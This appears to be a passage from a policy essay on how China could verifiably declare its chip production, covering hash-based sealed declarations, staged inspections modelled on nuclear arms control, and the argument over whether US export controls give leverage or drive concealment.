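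Totals would be more useful if China could prove that they matched secret plant-level figures. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose this kind of proof for nuclear weapons. Their system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. In the same way, China could prove that its recorded wafer starts added up to less than a treaty limit. The proof would cover only the records, so inspectors would still have to check that the records matched the wafers.

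### A sealed declaration

China could also hand over a complete declaration that the other side cannot read yet. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a method for North Korea, which would be reluctant to give the United States a map of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations.

The method uses a hash function, $H$, to calculate the same kind of short code that a factory could use to commit to its logs. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from such a code or find two messages that share one. Suppose China has four plants, A to D, which start 5,000, 5,000, 2,500 and 500 advanced wafers a month. It picks a long secret random number $r$ for each and calculates four codes:

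$$h_A = H(r_A, \text{A}, 5000), \quad \ldots, \quad h_D = H(r_D, \text{D}, 500)$$

It then combines them in pairs until one code is left:

$$h_{AB} = H(h_A, h_B), \quad h_{CD} = H(h_C, h_D), \quad R = H(h_{AB}, h_{CD})$$

China hands over only $R$, which can be as short as 64 characters. Without the random numbers, a computer could try every plausible wafer count for plant A until it found the one that produced $h_A$.

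Six months later, inspectors are due to visit plant B. China gives them B's entry, its random number, and the codes $h_A$ and $h_{CD}$, which reveal nothing about the other three plants. The inspectors calculate $h_B$, combine it with $h_A$ and then with $h_{CD}$, and compare the result with $R$. If China had changed 5,000 to 4,000 in the meantime, the result would not match $R$.

Philippe and colleagues also use the method to test completeness. They divide North Korea into 151,200 map squares and give each one an entry, even if it only records that nothing is there. If the United States suspects a site, it names the square, and North Korea has to open that entry. If the entry omits the site, a special inspection follows.

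A similar grid over China would have about 8 million squares, which a computer could easily handle because opening one entry would take only about two dozen codes. But a square near Shenzhen would measure nearly two kilometres on each side, so one entry might cover several of the Guanlan factories. China could also truthfully mark a square as containing a chip factory without declaring every production line inside it. For chips, the entries would therefore have to list buildings, production lines and processes.

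A sealed declaration can contain false figures from the start, and sealing only delays when enforcers might see the true ones. The delay is more useful for a list of urgently needed spare parts, which loses most of its value within a few years, than for a factory's address, which stays useful for as long as the factory runs. Each entry can have several layers, so China could open the wafer count first and the equipment list last.

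*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* describes a further benefit of early sealing: a state can later prove what its records contained before an agreement existed. China could seal records of its stock of TSMC dies and Samsung memory now, without publicly admitting that it has any. China would then find it harder to falsely claim a larger stockpile once a treaty gave it a reason to.

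### Exchange in steps

Both governments could seal complete declarations at the start and reveal them gradually. They might first exchange national totals, then let inspectors into one mature plant on each side, and give them access to the advanced lines only after a year without new restrictions on the plants already opened. Nuclear verification also grew in stages. Baker finds that its strongest systems all followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

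One side could begin disclosure alone. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state without a treaty partner could use sealed declarations, public random numbers and satellite images to show that randomly chosen missile silos were empty. Satellite images can't show whether a chip line is idle, so a Chinese demonstration would need cameras or invited visitors.

The early steps would be safe because they revealed little, but for the same reason they would give Washington little confidence. The exchange could also end after any step. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States then stopped sending its own six-monthly data, but neither could take back what it had already disclosed.

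### Leverage or concealment

Supporters of export controls can argue that Beijing would have no reason to negotiate without them. China opened its audit papers only after Congress threatened to delist its companies, and it has asked for relief from the HBM controls in trade talks. Conservative groups quoted by Semafor also call it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips and tools they need to catch up. On this view, a declaration would be welcome but wouldn't justify letting China buy better machines.

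Controls work as leverage only if the government that imposed them can lift them. Companies that complied with audit access requirements kept their New York listings. No comparable offer exists for chips, and one is becoming politically harder to make. Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi before their September summit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren supports all three bills that Republicans are helping to put into the defence package.

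Critics can reply that the controls have driven Chinese production out of sight. Huawei's suspected factory network grew after the company lost access to TSMC. Chinese plants are turning to domestic toolmakers, whose sales no foreign government can count. A strict limit on servicing would also keep ASML's engineers out of Chinese factories, where they are among the few foreigners who see which machines are running.

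The critics' case is strong for secrecy about equipment but weaker for secrecy in general. China created its national chip fund in 2014, five years before the United States added Huawei to the Entity List, and SMIC began publishing less about its processes before it was added too. Lifting every control would probably not lead SMIC to publish its yields, but it would remove the main penalty for disclosing them to inspectors.

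The incompatibility argument is therefore convincing for a detailed declaration that goes straight to Washington under current rules, but it doesn't rule out every form of disclosure. The two governments could keep the existing controls and agree that the United States would add no new ones to a plant because China had declared it. Undeclared plants would get no such protection, so declaring a plant would make its supplies safer. Washington would have to give up tightening controls on the production lines that worry it most, and China would need the promise written into American law, because BIS can change its own rules without notice. In December 2026 Congress was preparing to legislate in the opposite direction.
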